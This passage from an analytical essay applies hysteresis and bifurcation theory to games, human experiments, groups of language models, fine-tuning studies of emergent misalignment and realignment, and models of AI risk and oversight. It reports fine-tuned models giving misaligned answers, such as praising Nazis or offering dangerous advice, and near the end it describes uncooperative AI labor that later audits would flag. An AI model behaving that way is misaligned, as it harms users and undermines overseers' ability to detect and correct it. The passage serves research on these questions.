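One solution is m = 0, where both drivers choose at random. The right-hand side has slope 1/(2δ) at zero, so there is no other solution if δ is 1/2 or more. When δ falls below 1/2, the random state becomes unstable and two stable conventions appear, one for each side of the road. The lead is 0.24 at δ = 0.49, 0.71 at δ = 0.4 and 0.91 at δ = 0.3.

This is a supercritical pitchfork, so a convention fades without a jump as exploration rises. But if δ rises above 1/2 and then falls again, a new convention forms on a side determined by chance. A temporary increase in exploration can therefore change the convention.

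### A cusp in the cooperation game

The players in the first game can explore too. If the other player cooperates with probability y, cooperating gives a payoff 4y − d higher than defecting. Suppose both players explore at the same rate δ, and d changes slowly enough for them to settle. An equilibrium then disappears at each of the following thresholds.

| Exploration rate (δ) | Cooperation collapses at d = | Cooperation returns at d = |
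|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 3.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 2.53 | 1.47 |
| 1 or more | no jump | no jump |

This is a cusp with its tip at d = 2 and δ = 1. The payoff d is the normal factor. Exploration is a reversed splitting factor, since the two stable states exist only when exploration is low.

Exploration narrows the hysteresis loop, but it can also destroy cooperation. At d = 3, cooperation is stable until δ reaches about 0.28, when both players still cooperate 92 percent of the time. Just past that point they almost always defect, and reducing exploration to zero does not restore cooperation. At d = 1, mutual defection disappears at δ = 0.28, and the players go on cooperating after exploration ends. Temporarily raising exploration past the threshold thus moves the players to the risk-dominant outcome, which is defection when d is above 2 and cooperation when it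 is below. The collapse at d = 3 is irreversible in δ but hysteretic in d, since lowering d far enough would restore cooperation.

When d = 3, exploration by one player is enough to make both defect. If that player acts at random, the other expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects. When the first player stops exploring, it faces a defector and defects as well.

### Gains and losses without limit

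Leonardos and Piliouras prove that temporary exploration can make players worse off by any given factor in some games and better off by any given factor in others. For a factor of 50, their construction gives a game in which each player gets 100 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If their choices differ, the player who chose B gets 99 and the other gets 0.

Players who start near A and explore little stay there and earn almost 100. But A beats B by only 1 when the other player chooses A, while B beats A by 2 when the other chooses B, so A is the better choice only if the other player chooses it more than two-thirds of the time. A player choosing at random does so only half the time, so enough exploration by either player leads both to B, where they get 2 each. Exploration has the opposite effect if the player who chooses A alone gets 1.5 instead of 0. A is then the better choice once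 the other player chooses it more than a third of the time, and exploration moves players who were stuck at B from 2 to 100.

The loss can be this large because each learner responds only to the difference in payoff between its own two actions, given what the other does. The learning rule does not use the difference between the two outcomes, which is 98 points for each learner.

A second theorem describes the shape of the surface formed by all the equilibria at all exploration rates. In the cooperation game at d = 3, cooperating has the higher payoff only if the other player cooperates more than three-quarters of the time. Below that rate defecting has the higher payoff, so at equilibrium each player cooperates less than half the time. No equilibrium therefore has cooperation rates between one-half and three-quarters, whatever the exploration rates, and the surface has two separate pieces.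 Once exploration has moved the players off the upper piece, where cooperation is more frequent, no change in exploration returns them to it.

The surface is connected if the players prefer different outcomes, as in Battle of the Sexes, a game where both want to coordinate but each has a different favorite. Leonardos and Piliouras find two curves of folds there, consistent with a cusp in the two players' exploration rates. The final outcome then depends on how much each player explores and when.

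Their simulations illustrate both theorems. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation gave each player 3 and mutual caution gave each 1.5. The learners started near cooperation, increased exploration until the middle of the run, then reduced it to zero. They ended with a payoff of 1.5 each. In the Battle of the Sexes, changing only one agent's exploration schedule changed the outcome.

With ten actions per player, Leonardos and Piliouras started the learners from 100 different positions. After the same rise and fall in exploration, all 100 runs reached the best outcome, where the game's potential is 10. When one agent explored less, all of them ended at a potential of 9.56, even those that had started near the best outcome. Exploration erased the effect of the starting point in both cases. These are simulations of the equations, so they show what the theorems imply but are not evidence of how people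 or trained AI systems behave.

### Taxes, rationality and intelligence

In these models, a government can use taxes to get the same effect as changing players' exploration rates, because choices depend only on u/δ, the ratio of payoff to exploration rate. Taxing away half of a player's payoff changes its behavior exactly as doubling its exploration rate would. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010) used this in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* to show that a government could move two players from a poor equilibrium to a better one by gradually imposing a different tax on each and then gradually removing both taxes. Along some paths of tax changes, every small step benefits both players, but along others one player loses at first. Wolpert and colleagues suggest compensating that player with a bond that both players repay at the end.

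*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017) gives a numerical example with two Q-learners, who can coordinate on an outcome that pays them 5 and 4 or on one that pays them 10 and 2. They start at the first outcome. One player's exploration rate rises until only one equilibrium remains, then returns to its old value, and the players end at the second outcome. The total payoff is higher, but the second player is worse off.

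Wolpert and colleagues call the inverse of the exploration rate a player's "rationality" and show that it can also represent the player's cost of computing a strategy. In one of their examples, two players are near the edge of a good equilibrium and a small disturbance pushes them out of it. Restoring their original rationality, however slowly, would not bring them back. They conclude that a society may do well to stay away from such edges, even at some sacrifice.

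This parameter is the closest these models come to varying a player's intelligence, and it is not very close. A higher value means that a player more reliably picks the existing action with the higher payoff, not that it can think of new actions, predict others better or persuade them. Treating the parameter as capability would also lead to odd conclusions in the cooperation game. More rational players keep doing whatever they already do, whether cooperating or defecting, and at d = 3 the way to destroy cooperation is to make the players less rational.

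Greater capability could instead change the payoffs. A more capable player might find a more profitable way to defect, which would raise d in the worked game. The model then predicts that cooperation collapses when d reaches 4 and returns only when d falls to 0, but the claim that capability raises d would need its own evidence. The model also assumes that d rises for both players. If d rises above 4 for only one player, that player defects, the other follows, and both keep defecting after the first player's d falls back to 3.

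In the position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that more capable systems exploit existing patterns of behavior more effectively, which gives everyone else a stronger reason to adapt. They argue that this adaptation can tip a society into a worse equilibrium that is difficult or impossible to escape. They base this argument on general results about tipping points and do not measure how any threshold changes with capability.

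### Groups of students and the cost of effort

People in a laboratory get stuck as predicted for the first game. Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, had 128 Purdue University students play 60 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each student chose high effort (6) or low effort (1.5) and earned the lowest effort in the group minus c times their own effort. At c = 0.5, a student who chose high effort earned $3 if the other three did too and lost $1.50 if anyone else chose low effort. A student who chose low effort earned $0.75.

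Romero changed the cost c in small steps. In half the groups it rose from −0.05 to 1.05 and came back down, and in the other half it fell from 1.05 to −0.05 and went back up. At either extreme one choice was better whatever the others did, so the extremes should have reset each group. After each round the students learned whether all four had chosen high effort but did not see individual choices. All groups played three rounds at c = 0.5 on the way up and three on the way down.

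| Groups | Cost reaches 0.5 while | Rounds | Students choosing high effort | Groups achieving high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost first | rising | 16–18 | 88% | 85% |
| Low cost first | falling | 45–47 | 71% | 56% |
| High cost first | falling | 19–21 | 35% | 13% |
| High cost first | rising | 45–47 | 72% | 69% |

At the same cost of effort, groups that had started with a low cost succeeded 85 percent of the time, while groups that had started with a high cost succeeded 13 percent of the time. Temporarily cutting the cost raised the high-cost groups' success rate from 13 to 69 percent. Both sets of groups showed the predicted difference between rising and falling costs, though it was barely significant in the groups that started with a low cost.

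The results also depart from the model. Both sets of groups went through a cost above 1 before it fell to 0.5, so the model predicts the same low-effort state for both. Yet at 0.5, 56 percent of the groups in one set succeeded and only 13 percent in the other. The more successful groups had already worked together at low costs, and their members may have remembered that they could trust each other. They had also played about 25 more rounds, which could explain the difference instead. In either case, a group's state depended on more than its current behavior.

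Three rounds is a short time for players to settle, so Romero's data show that history matters over a 45-minute session, but not how long its effect would last if the cost stayed constant.

Romero's theory, which uses quantal response equilibria, predicts a hysteresis loop only if players respond strongly enough to payoffs. The required strength falls as the group grows, so larger groups should get stuck more easily. He also cites a related experiment by Weber, in which groups that grew gradually to twelve members kept up high effort while groups that started with twelve never reached it. In another, by Brandts and Cooper, effort stayed above its old level after a temporary bonus ended.

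As with the Colombian exporters, lasting differences between groups can be mistaken for an effect of history. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* reports a stag hunt experiment that assigned precedents at random. Precedent still mattered, but less than earlier studies of naturally arising precedents had suggested, and differences in attitudes to risk explained part of the gap. This problem hardly affects Romero's main comparison, because he imposed the costs himself.

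### Groups of language models

Language models can now replace the students in such experiments, and a May 2026 experiment found a clear hysteresis loop in groups of them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 copies of one model in a group and gave each copy one of two opposing opinions. At each step they picked a copy at random, told it the opinions of all the others and asked which opinion it supported. The copies had no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt offered no reward for agreeing.

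Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed the same curve. The group should therefore settle where

m = tanh[β(m + h)],

with m again the lead of one opinion over the other. This is the equation of the two drivers, with β in place of 1/(2δ) and an added term h for the model's own bias. The number β measures how strongly a copy follows the majority. If β is above 1 and the bias is small enough, the group can stay in the opinion that it would not have chosen from an even start. At β = 2, the formula allows this for any bias below about 0.27.

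For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell in this region. One of them set gender self-identification against biological sex classification. Groups that started evenly divided always moved to self-identification, but nearly all groups that started with a lead of 0.8 for biological sex classification stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, every group ended up favoring renewable energy.

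De Marzo and colleagues then added copies that never changed their opinion, and varied the balance of these stubborn copies from strongly favoring one side to strongly favoring the other and back. The group's opinion jumped at different points in the two directions, close to where the equation predicted. Adding 35 stubborn copies to the 50 ordinary ones flipped the group's opinion on the gender question, and it did not flip back when the 35 were removed. On energy, even 225 stubborn copies had only a temporary effect. The paper's abstract refers to "small numbers of adversarial agents," which is hard to reconcile with adding 35 to a group of 50.

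This matches the mathematics more closely than anything in Zeeman's papers, since the researchers measured β and h from individual choices and then predicted the group's thresholds. But the copies were stating opinions, with nothing to gain or lose. "Misaligned" here means that a group holds the view opposite to the one it reaches from an even start. The term does not imply harm or a failure to cooperate with overseers. The control parameter was social pressure, and the models did not change.

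Most experiments in which language models play for payoffs have not tested for hysteresis. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplied all the payoffs in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by different factors. In this game, defecting always earns a player more in a single round. Each factor was tested in separate ten-round games that started afresh, so the design could not reveal hysteresis. *The Memory Curse* (2026) kept the payoffs fixed and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. The number of visible rounds would matter in a test for hysteresis, because agents that have no memory and see no history cannot respond to the others' last moves.

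A direct test would repeat Romero's experiment with language models. It would raise and lower the cost of effort within one continuous game, hold each value for many rounds, and compare agents that see the history with agents that do not. The equations alone cannot predict the result because, as *Be Careful Who You Trust* notes of its stag hunt experiments, theories of how players settle on one equilibrium do not establish that language models form and revise beliefs as those theories assume.

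## Language models retrained and then trained back

In the groups of 50 copies, opinions changed while the model stayed the same. Other researchers change the model itself and then try to change it back. Most use fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In preference training, a form of fine-tuning, each example is a pair of answers, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

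A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them to reduce a measure of error. This measure is a potential that researchers can write down, which critics said Zeeman's models of dogs and nations lacked. The training examples and settings shape this potential, so either can serve as a control parameter.

However, the weights change only during training. When training stops, they stay where they are, whether or not they have reached the bottom of a valley. A model that keeps its new behavior after a round of bad training is therefore not evidence of hysteresis, which has to be shown by training the model further.

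### A preference setting raised and then lowered

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) makes the most explicit claim of hysteresis. Pollanen used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a preference-training method with an adjustable setting called β. He trained fresh copies of three open models, each with 7 billion parameters, at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. One of the three, Mistral-7B, had a positive score on a few logic questions only in a narrow band of β around 0.01. Near the edges of that band, copies that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a training run, could have scores on opposite sides of zero.

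To test for hysteresis, Pollanen compared two paths to β = 0.01, with five seeds each. One path was 200 training steps at 0.01, and the other was 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. A positive score means the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

| Test questions | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
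| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

A rank-based test on the logic scores gave a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest this test can give with five pairs, so the second path must have done worse with every seed. The difference is probably real, but the logic score averages only three questions, so a drop of 0.41 could come from a single question shifting by about 1.2.

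The second path also had twice as many training steps. To Pollanen, this makes the result more striking, since more training might be expected to help. But extra preference training can also weaken abilities that the preferences do not involve. A third group trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would have separated the effect of the higher setting from that of the extra steps.

Pollanen's reading of β is a further problem. The paper treats a larger β as stronger "alignment pressure". In the method as Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023, β is the price of moving away from the starting model, so a larger β holds the model closer to where it began. DPO minimizes −ln σ(βΔ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and Δ is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. If people prefer an answer a share p of the time, the average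 error is lowest at

Δ = ln(p/(1 − p))/β.

For p = 0.9, this is about 220 at β = 0.01 and 110 at β = 0.02, so a settled model would have moved half as far at the higher β. Pollanen similarly suggests that the pull toward the starting model may dominate above the band.

In a short run, a larger β can act as pressure after all, because it multiplies the early updates, but AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, largely cancels that effect by rescaling each step. The runs were short. The preference margins in the main Mistral sweep never exceed 8.3. If they are in the same units as Δ, this suggests that the model was still very far from settling after 200 steps.

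The experiment is reasonable evidence of path dependence, since a longer history with a different first half led to lower scores. It is not evidence of two settled states at β = 0.01. Pollanen also writes that the system "cannot return to its original state", but the experiment included no attempt to restore the logic score.

### Bad advice, good advice, bad advice

Researchers have run more experiments of this kind on emergent misalignment, because developers want to know whether they can undo it. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who named the effect, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. In conversations unrelated to code, the model's responses then included praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice.

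In two other reports from 2025, the change between aligned and misaligned behavior looked abrupt and easy to reverse. Edward Turner and colleagues described a sharp transition between the two in a small test setup. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore alignment.

A sharp transition during training need not be a bifurcation. If r is fixed at 0.01 in the fold formula, dx/dt = r + x², there is no equilibrium. A state that starts far to the left takes about 31 time units to cross to the far right. It spends about 27 of them between −0.5 and 0.5, where it seems to have settled, and then moves away rapidly, although r never changed. Training steps measure time, and a model can change suddenly after a long quiet period while its training data stay the same.

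Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, and that stopping early could usually prevent it. The misalignment appeared consistently across random seeds in only 2 of the 12 open models they tested.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They kept the original weights frozen and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Some runs went from risky advice to safe advice and back to risky, and others went the opposite way.

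At intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. A second model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Misalignment rose sharply when training on risky advice began. It then fell within 40 examples of safe advice and stayed low through a second round of risky advice. Taken alone, this looks like a one-way switch, where realignment protects the model from becoming misaligned again.

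But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, and realignment lost most of its apparent speed. Answer length had changed along with the quality of the advice between the outward and return paths, which can produce a false hysteresis loop.

They also looked for a sudden change in the direction the adapter's weights move, which Turner's group had reported as an internal sign of a transition. They found one at about step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases.

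This undermines the claim that realigned models resist new misalignment. It also means that figures such as 40 examples or a few hundred may depend as much on the datasets as on the models. It does not refute Wang and colleagues, who used other models and data.

Training a model only on risky advice and then only on safe advice cannot show whether there is hysteresis, even if both phases are the same length. It is like moving a from 3 to −3 in the worked example. There is only one valley at each end, so the ball always comes back, even though there is a wide hysteresis loop in between. Easy realignment shows only that the change can be reversed. To find hysteresis, an experimenter would have to stop partway, at a mixture of safe and risky advice where both kinds of behavior might be stable.

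Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation, with the share of code ranging from 0 to 100 percent. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time at every share up to 90 percent. Pure insecure code does misalign the model on such questions, so most of the change must happen between 90 and 100 percent, which makes that range a promising place to look for a jump. But every copy started from the original model, so the results cover only the change toward misalignment, not the return.

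### Traces that standard questions miss

Dubiński and colleagues also asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the insecure-code training data. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time when insecure code made up 20 percent of the training data, and 25.0 percent of the time when it made up 90 percent. The same copies had looked aligned without the instruction. The estimated threshold would therefore be near 100 percent if only the standard questions were used, but below 20 percent with the coding format.

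In another experiment, they trained models first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the standard questions became very rare. With the coding instruction, GPT-4o still gave them 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times as often as without it, while the original model gave none.

This trace could persist without a second valley, because conversation examples push the weights only in directions that affect conversation. If few of the examples resemble a coding template, the training error hardly depends on what the model does with one, so the earlier habit stays where it was, like a ball on a level floor. Some harmless examples in the coding format might remove it. The trace was also smaller in the runs with more harmless examples, so it may only have been fading slowly.

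A much larger comparison found, as Wang and colleagues did, that realignment usually works. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested every combination of 12 ways of causing misalignment and 12 sets of aligned training data in each of three open models. For most of the aligned sets, little misalignment remained, whatever had caused it. But the paper reports results on one broad set of questions, so it could have missed misalignment that persisted only in particular contexts.

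Repeating the cycle gives a different kind of evidence, because a hysteresis loop like the one in the worked example is the same each time. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports five rounds of misaligning and realigning Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. In one version, the same pairs of answers were used in both directions, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. With each round, the model was less unsafe after misalignment training and more unsafe after realignment training than in the round before, until the two levels converged. The paper concludes that the processes are "not reversible", and the model did not retrace its path. But the difference between the two levels shrank over the five rounds, whereas in the cusp model it would stay the same. A more likely explanation is a loss of plasticity, the ability to learn from new examples, which researchers have documented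 in networks that learn one task after another.

With a different realignment dataset, the unsafety score fell only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round. It later settled at about 0.77, and further training in either direction hardly changed it. Someone who had tried only that dataset might have concluded that the model could not be realigned, although the swapped pairs worked much better.

The best way to reverse a change may also be a different intervention from the one that caused it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* compares activity patterns inside models before and after harmful fine-tuning, which strengthened some patterns and weakened others. Strengthening some of the weakened patterns while the model was running, a technique called steering, restored aligned behavior in the misaligned models. Yet many of the patterns that worked best for this did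 little to misalign the original model when the researchers suppressed them. This asymmetry is between two interventions, neither of which was increased and then decreased, so it is not evidence of hysteresis.

### Persistence without retraining

A language model's behavior can also persist while its weights stay the same, because its earlier output becomes part of the input for what it generates next. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) steered models by changing the activations of single neurons. Steering one neuron in Qwen3-4B switched the model's answers from English to Chinese, and steering one in Llama-3.1-8B made the model multiply when asked to add.

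When the push ended partway through an answer, the Llama model went back to adding, but the Qwen model kept writing in Chinese. The second result resembles bistability, since the model could write in either language without a push. To find the cause, Liu ran a control that forced the opening of the answer. The results split 11 of 12 cases against none, and Liu traced the persistence to the text already written, calling it "an in-context momentum effect rather than a neuron-held bistable state".

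Whether this is hysteresis depends on whether the system includes the transcript. With the transcript, the model's past affects its later behavior, as it does for Dixit's firm. A new conversation starts in English because the model itself retains nothing from the previous one. The arithmetic result suggests that even a transcript does not always maintain a behavior.

Liu's measurements also show that an experimenter who stops too early can misjudge a threshold. A push about 29 percent as large as the model's internal state produced Chinese from the first token (a word or part of a word), while a push of about 20 percent took 96 tokens to produce it. Someone who read only the first 50 tokens would have concluded that the weaker push did nothing.

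*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) also found that behavior carries forward within a conversation, in tests of three models on six datasets. The effect was strongest for refusals and weakest for invented facts, and it disappeared when the conversation was inconsistent.

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) distinguishes temporary from lasting changes in a model's output. The experiments repeatedly fed a model's output back to it and at one point inserted foreign text, which could be off-topic filler, gibberish or a passage from another run. Many runs switched to a different kind of output right after the insertion, but most did not keep producing it. In the main version of the loop, insertions of up to 400 tokens never produced lasting changes in as many as half the runs. The exact share depended on how the researchers sorted the outputs into kinds, and it was only 10 percent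 under one coarse sorting.

Agents that keep notes between conversations have a longer-lasting memory. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers changed an agent's description of itself, let it gather 50 items of memory under the new description, and then restored the old description while keeping the memories. The agent's answers remained almost as far from its original ones as before the restoration, which is consistent with hysteresis carried by memory.

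The measure was too sensitive to support that conclusion. The researchers measured how much of the text would have to change to turn one answer into another. Editing the description alone put the answers 0.73 to 0.77 away from the original, and adding the memories raised the distance only to between 0.75 and 0.83. The paper acknowledges that any change in the prompt may reword an answer that much without changing its substance. Adding 50 neutral memories without ever editing the description would have shown how much distance comes from rewording alone.

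*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) added memory to an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model by giving it a numerical mood, stored outside the model. After each turn, a simple program scored the tone of the conversation, updated the mood, and inserted it into the next prompt. Every agent went through the same 25-turn dialogue, which became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan measured hysteresis as the area between the mood's path down and its path back up.

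| Agent | Area of the loop | Recovered by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0 | 0 of 5 runs |
| Stored mood, no momentum | 4.36 | 5 of 5 |
| Momentum 0.8 | 6.85 | 5 of 5 |
| Momentum 0.95 | 21.19 | 0 of 5 |

The zero in the first row is true "by construction", as the paper states. The other rows follow largely from the update rule. With no momentum, the stored mood is simply the previous turn's tone score, so the loop of 4.36 comes from a delay of one turn. With momentum μ, the rule is

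uₜ₊₁ = μuₜ + (1 − μ)(âₜ − aₜ), aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + uₜ₊₁,

where a is the mood, u its rate of change and â the tone score. If the tone stays constant, the only equilibrium is a = â, whatever happened earlier. A disturbance shrinks by a factor of √μ per turn on average, so it halves in about 6 turns at μ = 0.8 and in about 27 turns at μ = 0.95. The last agent failed to recover in a 25-turn dialogue because the dialogue was shorter than its half-life.

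These loops are therefore slow responses of the kind a fast sweep produces when there is only one stable state. Feedback could in principle create a second stable mood, because mood and text affect each other. A test for one would have to hold the other speaker's tone constant for many turns, starting once from a good mood and once from a bad one.

### What a valid test needs

None of these experiments raised a control parameter, lowered it through the same values, and waited at each one for the model to settle. The share of risky advice in the training data would be a good parameter for such a test. An experimenter would match the lengths of the safe and risky answers, start with only safe advice, raise the risky share to 100 percent in small steps, and then lower it through the same steps. The steps should be smallest near 100 percent, where GPT-4o changed. At each step, training would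 continue until the rate of misaligned answers stopped changing.

To check whether a gap between the way up and the way down lasts, the experimenter would double the training at each share, then double it again. If a gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 10 and then to 5, the model is only slow to settle. If the gap stays near 20, the model probably has two settled states.

The model has had more training on the way down than on the way up, and Pollanen's comparison had the same weakness. Control copies would therefore train for the same number of steps, each at a fixed share. In preference training, the experimenter would also have to keep the same reference model for the whole sweep, because replacing it partway would change the landscape.

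The questions must include neutral ones and some that resemble each kind of training data. Every measurement should start from an empty conversation so that earlier messages cannot affect the result. For an agent with stored notes, the experimenter would run the test once with the notes kept and once with them erased. If the hysteresis loop disappears when the notes are erased, it is a property of the agent, and one can undo it without changing the model.

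Studies should report results for each seed separately, because near a threshold some copies will switch and others won't, as in Pollanen's sweep, and an average would hide the jumps. A second full cycle would show whether the loop repeats or closes, as it did over the five rounds with Llama 3.1.

The size of the training steps should also affect the loop. Each step uses a small random batch of examples, which jostles the weights, and larger steps jostle them more. As with the ball in the landscape, stronger jostling should narrow the loop, so a loop found at one step size may be absent at a larger one. A developer who wanted to bring a model back could try larger steps before concluding that it was stuck.

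The same procedure would work for any control parameter an experimenter can set and reset. This includes a model's capability, which none of these studies raised and then lowered.

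## Bifurcation models of AI systems and of AI oversight

Without an experiment that raises and lowers an AI's capability, the nearest substitute is a mathematical model. Several recent models apply folds and cusps to AI systems or to the people who oversee them. Their value depends mainly on where their equations come from.

### An assumed potential for misalignment

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) comes closest to Zeeman's method. The state variable x is a single attribute of an AI system, such as its degree of misalignment. The control parameter α might be the computing power used in training, the system's "agenticness", or the strength of attacks on its safeguards. Perrier assumes that the system stays in a safe state near x = 0 while α is below a critical value. Above that value, the safe state disappears and x jumps far from 0. Since α fluctuates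 at random, it sometimes crosses the threshold and causes a loss that grows with x.

Perrier concludes that the probability of crossing the threshold and the probability of an extreme loss become nearly the same, and that losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. If this were right, a regulator could limit the risk of catastrophe by keeping α away from the threshold, without any data on catastrophes.

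The paper's working example is the potential V = x³ − αx, whose slope is 3x² − α. If α is negative, the slope is positive everywhere, so there is no equilibrium and the state decreases without limit. If α is positive, there is a stable equilibrium at x = √(α/3), which is about 0.06 at α = 0.01 and 1 at α = 3. The paper's argument depends on a safe state below the threshold and a very large one just above it, but this potential has no stable state below the threshold, and the one just above it is close to 0.

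Reversing the sign of α fixes half of this problem. The valley then exists below the threshold and vanishes at it, but the system has no second valley to jump to, as it would in a cusp. In the worked example of a cusp with b = 3, the ball jumps from −1 to 2 when a reaches 2, and it has only moved to 2.10 by a = 3. Every crossing in a cusp would therefore cause a loss of about the same size. A loss would exceed any smaller amount exactly when the system crosses the threshold, but this is almost true by definition, and the losses would not have a heavy tail.

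The proof also relies on two incompatible assumptions. Perrier first assumes that x is infinite at the threshold and shrinks as α moves past it. Extreme losses would then occur only in a narrow band just above the threshold, but Perrier equates them with every value of α beyond that band. Taken literally, this means that the probability of a loss above y never falls to zero, however large y is. Perrier then assumes that x grows with distance from the threshold, as √(α/3) does. If the loss is x², it equals α/3, so it has a heavy tail only if α does.

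A corrected version of the first case produces a heavy tail. If x is 1/√α just above a threshold at 0 and the loss is x², the loss exceeds y only when α is between 0 and 1/y. For large y, the loss is therefore about a tenth as likely to exceed 10y as to exceed y. However, this requires x to become infinite at the threshold, which does not happen in the fold or the cusp.

Nearly all the objections to Zeeman's dog model apply here. Nobody has measured x or α, or shown that misalignment has a potential function, and the jump is an assumption of the model. Perrier concedes that the meaning of α is debatable, and recommends monitoring it only where someone can identify such a parameter. The model also has no hysteresis, because the loss depends only on the current value of α and returns to zero as soon as α falls below the threshold. Perrier marked the March 2025 version as under peer review.

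### A router that reinforces its own choices

In some large language models, called mixtures of experts, a router saves computation by sending each token to only a few of the model's sub-networks, or experts. Sometimes the router sends nearly all tokens to the same few experts and the rest sit idle. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (Kiselev, 2026) derives a cusp for this imbalance from a learning rule.

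The model has two experts, each with a score. The probability of sending a token to an expert is proportional to exp(score/T), so a higher temperature T makes the choice more even. After each choice, the chosen expert's score rises by a small step proportional to a, which makes that expert more likely to get later tokens. Both scores decay at a rate γ, and an outside bias, such as skewed data, can favor one expert.

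When the steps are small, the randomness averages out. The difference y between the scores then follows

dy/dt = a tanh(y/2T) − γy + h,

where h is the difference between the two outside biases. The system moves downhill on the potential

V(y) = γy²/2 − 2aT ln cosh(y/2T) − hy.

At equilibrium, one expert's lead over the other satisfies the same equation as one opinion's lead in the groups of 50 language models, with β = a/(2γT) and a bias of h/a.

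If a is at most 2γT, there is one stable state. Above that there are two, as long as h lies between two folds at ±H, where

H = 2γT(sinh q cosh q − q) and cosh² q = a/(2γT).

With a = 4 and γ = T = 1, H is about 1.07. Sweeping the bias slowly up and down gives the following loads.

| Bias toward expert 1 (h) | Tokens sent to expert 1 while h rises | While h falls |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
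| −1 | 0.7% | 90% |
| 0 | 2% | 98% |
| 1 | 10% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Removing the bias leaves 98 percent of the tokens with one expert. Kiselev writes that recovering balance requires crossing a fold, but at these settings crossing one only moves the overload to the other expert, because no balanced state is stable. To restore balance, an engineer has to weaken the feedback, either by raising T or γ or by penalizing uneven load, which in effect subtracts the strength of the penalty from a. Here a penalty of 2 would be enough.

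Going from two experts to three adds hysteresis in the feedback strength a. With N equal experts, the balanced state becomes unstable at a = NγT. With two experts and no bias, the load then moves away from balance gradually. With three, Kiselev's equations already have a second, unbalanced stable state once a exceeds about 2.75γT. When a rises past 3γT, one expert's share jumps from a third to about 81 percent, and it returns to a third only when a falls below about 2.75γT.

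Kiselev simulated the rule with random batches of tokens, swept h up and down, and found a hysteresis loop whose width grew with a, as the formula predicts. This shows that the averaging step is sound, but not that real routers follow the rule. In real training, a router's scores depend on each input and change to reduce the model's prediction error.

Kiselev also trained a few very small networks in this way. A strong bias sent nearly all inputs to one expert and increased the error, and a penalty on uneven load reduced both effects. In one network, upward and downward sweeps ended differently because the two experts had swapped roles. Kiselev says the networks that pick a single expert for each input do not test the fold formula. These networks also had "dead-router" regions, where recovery was much harder for reasons the smooth model does not capture.

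Most of the 1970s objections do not apply to this model, because its potential follows from the learning rule, its folds have numerical positions, and anyone can count the tokens that each expert receives. However, the model lacks evidence for the learning rule. It also describes how work is divided inside a network, which does not by itself show whether an AI cooperates with its overseers.

### Cooperative and uncooperative AI labor

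In work led by David Johnston, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI published a model in 2026 that addresses cooperation directly. The model tracks the AI labor used to build the next generation of AI, dividing it into a cooperative and an uncooperative pool. Behavior counts as uncooperative if later, better audits would flag it and it tends to produce more behavior of the same kind in successor systems.

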